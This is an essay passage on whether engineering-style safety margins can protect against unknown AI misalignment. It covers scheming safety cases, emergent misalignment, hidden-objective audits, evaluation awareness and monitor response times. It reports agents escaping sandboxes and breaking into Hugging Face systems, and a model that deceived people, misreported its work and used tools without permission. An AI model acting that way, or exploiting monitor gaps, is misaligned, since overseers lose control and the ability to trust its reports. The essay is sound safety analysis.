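Two of the developers' frameworks do have thresholds for misalignment, but these also mostly measure ability. Google DeepMind's applies to models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out the models significantly undermining human control. Anthropic's applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage *if* something directed them towards it.

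This is a reasonable place to start, because a model that can't evade oversight probably can't do much harm, whatever its tendencies. METR also considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, so its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on ability. But once a model is able to evade oversight, its developer needs evidence about what it tends to do. Both companies list such evidence among the things they may consider, but neither gives a number for how much would be enough.

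Developers could try counting how often a model misbehaves. Suppose monitors catch a model deceiving its users 100 times in a million tasks, and catch its successor doing so ten times. The successor may deceive people a tenth as often, or it may deceive them just as often and hide it better. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried that they had learned to avoid detection. Because the count can fall when a model deceives less or when it hides its deception better, it doesn't rank models by alignment, and so it fails the first requirement for a margin.

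Another candidate is *monitorability*, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants developers to focus on monitorability when showing that a model can safely pass the first of its proposed limits, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Testers could measure monitorability by planting known problems and counting how many the monitors catch. That would give an ordered scale, and it may be the most useful of the existing options. But it measures whether people would notice a bad aim, not whether the model has one, and testers can only plant the kinds of problems that someone has thought of.

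OpenAI has asked for more evidence of alignment without saying what unit to measure it in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and will extend its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on security and on restricting what models in training can reach.

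## Whether headroom could protect against unknown alignment failures

Even without a unit for alignment, developers can leave headroom. They can stop training below the level of ability that worries them, and they can add more safeguards than the known failures require. The argument that this would also protect against kinds of misalignment nobody has seen depends on five premises:

1. Unknown failures lie further along a scale that developers already measure.
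2. Weaker models, or deliberately flawed ones, fail first and visibly, as reduced-round ciphers do.
3. Added safeguards help against any kind of failure, which requires that they don't all fail together.
4. The model that developers test behaves like the model that people use.
5. Competition doesn't lead developers to spend the margin.

AES satisfies most of these premises fairly well. The best attacks on it have mostly been improved versions of known ones, and they break versions with fewer rounds first. Banks use the same function that cryptanalysts attack, and if a bank dropped three rounds without telling anyone, nobody else could read its messages. SIKE didn't satisfy the first premise, and a larger prime couldn't have made it secure.

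### Safety cases and the security mindset

People who compare AI with older kinds of engineering have drawn different lessons. Some want developers to write *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case doesn't create a margin, but a developer who relied on a margin would have to defend it in the safety case.

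Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched such a case for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They cautiously assumed that the model is misaligned, much as aircraft engineers assume that their metal is weaker than average. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) approves of this assumption but notes that it departs from normal practice, in which engineers usually list the hazards first and then show that they have dealt with each one.

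A list of hazards can contain only what someone has thought of. An argument that a model is unable to scheme would also cover schemes that nobody has listed, so it comes closer to the protection against unknown failures that headroom is supposed to provide. The argument no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough to scheme.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) attempts the harder argument that a model is honest. Developers would train the model by having AI systems debate each other before a judge. The safety case rests on four claims: the model has become good at debating, being good at debating implies that it is mostly honest, it won't become significantly less honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors.

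Tolerance for errors is a kind of headroom. Suppose a company asks a model 10,000 questions a year and can absorb 100 wrong answers. If the model gets 50 wrong at random, the company has a safety factor of 2. But a dishonest model could deliberately get the 50 most important questions wrong. The company's tolerance for random mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how many deliberate ones it could survive.

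OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, similar to a safety case, before anyone continues a frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

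Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew a less encouraging lesson from computer security. His fictional dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part is "ordinary paranoia", where a programmer imagines what adversaries might try and blocks it. The harder part is designing a system whose security depends on fewer assumptions.

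A programmer who encrypts a file of passwords has to assume that nobody steals the key. A better design stores only a hash of each password, so there is no key to steal. Yuval's round counter for TREYFER was a similar repair, because it removed the repetition that slide attacks rely on.

On this view, headroom is mostly ordinary paranoia. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that people building a very novel system can't look up best practices and have to invent their own. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares a very capable AI with an intelligent attacker, because the AI may find ways to optimise that its designers didn't foresee. In this respect the AI differs from a load on a beam, which doesn't search for the weakest joint.

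However, margins can be useful even against an intelligent adversary. Cryptanalysts search for weak points too, and AES's three spare rounds have held for a quarter of a century. AI poses a greater difficulty because the adversary, if there is one, may be the system itself. A misaligned model could affect the tests, the records and even the training of its successor, whereas cryptanalysts can't alter the cipher they attack.

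Critics doubt that such an adversary would exist. Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that these systems make predictions without having prediction as a goal, so they have no reason to look for ways to make the world more predictable. He also expects capabilities to keep improving fairly smoothly, without suddenly making every alignment technique useless. If he is right, the unknowns are more like those of ordinary engineering, and a margin is more likely to help.

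The incidents of 2026 support part of each position. OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. They found a route their developers hadn't foreseen, as Arbital warned could happen. But they seem to have pursued the task too hard, and nothing in the incident suggests a lasting plan against their developers.

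### Unknown failures on known scales

Staying below a capability threshold protects against an unknown failure only if that failure comes with greater ability. OpenAI's perplexity measurements give this idea some support. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the following log-perplexity values on OpenAI's own code, where lower values mean better predictions.

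| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities (a forecast) |

The scale puts the models in a sensible order. But Pachocki matched most of these abilities to values after OpenAI had observed them, and nobody could have used the scale to predict what a model at 0.76 would do. The last row is a forecast that OpenAI will be able to check. Even if it is correct, it covers only what models can do, and a deceptive model could predict text as well as an honest one.

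Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed value on the scale until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his fear that from 2027 AI could speed up advances in training more than advances in safety. The limit gives researchers time to look for failures wherever on the scale they begin, so the proposal doesn't require the scale to predict misalignment. This argument for a limit is easier to defend than a claim to know how far a model is below the point of danger.

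*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on tasks for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in novel ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

One explanation is that the model had more chances to go wrong. Suppose it takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps. A test of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of revealing this, while a task of 5,000 steps has a 39 percent chance. The failure would then come from a larger load of a known kind, and developers could have predicted it by measuring the length of tasks. OpenAI's comment that persistence creates more opportunities for unwanted actions fits this explanation.

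But a long task can also give a model reasons to act in ways it never would in a short one. A model that hits an obstacle after three hours may look for a way around it, while a model with a ten-minute task never gets that far. The rate in short tests could then be zero, and multiplying it by any number would not give the rate in long tasks. Engineers learned from the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to check whether a bridge deck is stiff enough for the wind. That check now seems obvious to them, and the need to check task length may likewise seem obvious only in hindsight.

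*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) defends the comparison with engineering and uses it to argue that alignment researchers must put limits on the worst outcomes, under partly adversarial uncertainty, rather than settle for a good average. If a model passes 99.9 percent of a test, the paper considers the failures in the remaining 0.1 percent more informative than the score. It cites aircraft certification, in which manufacturers have to address specific failure modes. Certification is a good model for failures people can describe, but it helps less with unknown ones, because nobody can write a test for a failure mode they can't describe.

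### Weak models and deliberately flawed ones

Developers could learn from weaker models the way cryptanalysts learn from seven-round AES. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. This approach makes sense if problems grow gradually with scale.

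Shortening a cipher by removing rounds makes it easier to attack, but weakening a model can make it safer. A model that can't keep a story consistent can't deceive its testers for long, so tests on it reveal little about what a more capable model would conceal. The first model with a bad aim worth hiding might also be the first able to hide it.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, illustrates the problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it was also better at complex tasks. Tests on the older model would therefore have made the newer one look more honest than it was. However, this failure was visible enough for OpenAI to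 catch it before release.

Researchers can come closer to a reduced-round cipher by deliberately giving a model a flaw and studying the effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

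This supports the hope that flawed models fail visibly, since a small, cheap experiment revealed a kind of failure that might otherwise have surprised a developer. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that behaved badly only when a request contained a certain trigger. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found little wrong.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that weaker models fail first. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, showed almost no misalignment after the same training unless the researchers asked for answers formatted as code. Other researchers later produced the effect in much smaller models with different training examples. So a small model may show a failure, but a developer who trains it on the wrong examples could miss the failure and conclude that the larger model is safe.

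Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested detection more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give whatever answers it believed would score well with a flawed grading program, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that found it had access to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and did not find the aim.

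The result is encouraging for developers, who have that access to their own models, but less so for outside testers, who don't. However, four teams are a small sample, and the teams knew there was something to find. The researchers also planted the aim partly through documents in the training data, which the teams could search. If an aim developed by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

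Cryptanalysts who attack seven rounds of AES are studying the same round that the full cipher repeats. But a flaw that researchers plant in a model may work quite differently from one that arises in ordinary training, so detecting it gives weaker evidence about the real system. Experiments with planted flaws seem most useful for rejecting safeguards, because nobody should rely on a method to find an unknown aim if it can't find one that researchers planted.

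### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Extra safeguards could help even if nobody has predicted or diagnosed the misalignment, which may be the best argument for headroom. For example, running a model on a computer without an internet connection limits what it can do, whether it tries to steal data, cheat on a test or do something no one has imagined.

The barrier itself can fail. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, but OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on closed environments alone, and it now monitors models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

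Layers give much less protection when one weakness can defeat them all, as with the inspections that all missed cracks behind the same bracket. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, makes the same point about physical barriers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies it to alignment, where using more techniques adds nothing if they all fail under the same conditions. Some failure modes affect only one technique. For example, debate may not work if false claims are easier to argue for than true ones. The paper presents seven general failure modes as a greater concern because they could affect many techniques at once.

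Companies create this problem when they use similar models for different jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI model writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three come from the same base model, they share blind spots. The first may introduce a flaw that the second doesn't notice and the third never tests for. A company that uses its own models to monitor one another could have the same problem.

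A flaw can also spread from one model to the next, because developers use existing models to produce training data for new ones and to grade their answers. A misaligned grader might reward behaviour it should penalise, and its later account of the grading would be unreliable. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to track every such use, so that they can undo the effects if they later find that a model was misaligned.

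*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that even an independent safeguard can act too late. OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. When a critical security boundary has likely been violated, its teams should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

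An agent could therefore have up to an hour to act, even if everyone follows the rules. That may be short enough to stop a slow search for weaknesses, but copying a password takes seconds. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal for a faster response, in which the most serious alerts would automatically pause a run. This would help more than adding a second slow monitor.

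Developers also must give up some of these protections when they release a model. During training, OpenAI can cut off a model's internet access entirely. But a model that books travel or repairs software for customers needs access to other systems, and OpenAI acknowledges that alignment matters more as access widens. So the safeguards whose effectiveness depends least on the kind of failure are strongest before the model is put to use. Extra rounds don't have this drawback, since they slow a cipher down without limiting what it can do.

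### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a cipher, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information from users.

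To see how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort their results, suppose that it misbehaves in 10 percent of the tasks it classifies as real use and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests. Suppose also that it never classifies real use as a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% | 1.02 times |
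| 20.6% | 8.1% | 10% | 1.23 times |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% | 5.3 times |

At 20.6 percent, the test is still informative, and a modest safety factor could allow for the distortion. At 90 percent, a developer would measure about a fifth of the real rate of misbehaviour. The correction also depends on how differently the model behaves when it recognises a test. If the model recognised every test and never misbehaved in one, the measured rate would be zero, and no factor could correct it.

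Researchers can't directly measure whether a model is aware of being tested, either. They mostly rely on the model writing in its reasoning that it may be in a test, so they miss cases where it notices but doesn't write it down. If the measured rate of awareness falls, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may have stopped mentioning that it might be in a test.

The Comet's fatigue test was misleading for a similar reason, but de Havilland's engineers could have avoided the problem by testing an unaltered cabin. Developers have no equally simple remedy, because a model that learns to handle varied situations may also learn to recognise when it is being tested.

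Developers can still reduce the problem. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, setting thresholds that would block further training, and hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. If graders penalised suspicious thoughts, training could teach the model to leave them out, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't ensure that a model behaves the same way after its release.

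Monitoring real use avoids some of the distortion, and OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model this way. But monitoring finds failures only after they have begun, so, like inspecting aircraft for cracks, it is suitable only for failures that someone can catch in time.

### Margins under competition

Maintaining a margin takes resources, and an AI developer can remove one far more easily than an airline can make a wing thinner. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. A competitor that skipped monitoring could serve about a fifth more customers with the same computing.

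Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, which narrowed its promise to pause, is the clearest evidence that competition can shrink a margin. Anthropic may be right that if it paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. But every developer that isn't clearly ahead can make the same argument, and it is strongest when the race is closest.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra points the other way. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In some cases it turned to outside tools without asking permission. But it had become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding such "laziness".

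In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's decision to cancel the release good news, but noted that it left Anthropic in a strong position. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models for a while. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI still planned to use the same underlying model for later versions, with further training to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI therefore kept most of the work behind the release it gave up.

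OpenAI's single decision to cancel a release is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A model that misreports its work is a bad product, so safety and commercial interest both favoured waiting. According to Zvi, Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the "normal course". The decision shows that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that the company would hold back a model that customers liked and whose dangers they couldn't see, which is the case that matters most for an unknown failure. Anthropic's policy change, by contrast, concerned what a developer will do when caution and competition conflict.

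Both companies have since accepted delays that are harder to explain as ordinary product decisions. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this had come "at a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, they now improve as much in six weeks as they did in about twelve weeks a year before.

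Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents. The blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. But he notes that its products kept appearing on schedule, and he doubts anyone can audit the rest.

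Airlines and banks face this problem less because US law sets the safety factor of 1.5 for every aircraft manufacturer, and the AES standard fixes the number of rounds. A shared rule could likewise keep AI developers from gaining an advantage by cutting safeguards. OpenAI has asked for common standards for this reason, and Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations.

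A common rule would protect whatever margin it required, but that margin could still be too small or of the wrong kind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks very small. He agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Aviation regulators could settle on a safety factor of 1.5 after years of flights and broken test specimens. AI regulators can already require delays, outside testers and limits on capability, but they have no comparable record for deciding how much alignment to require.
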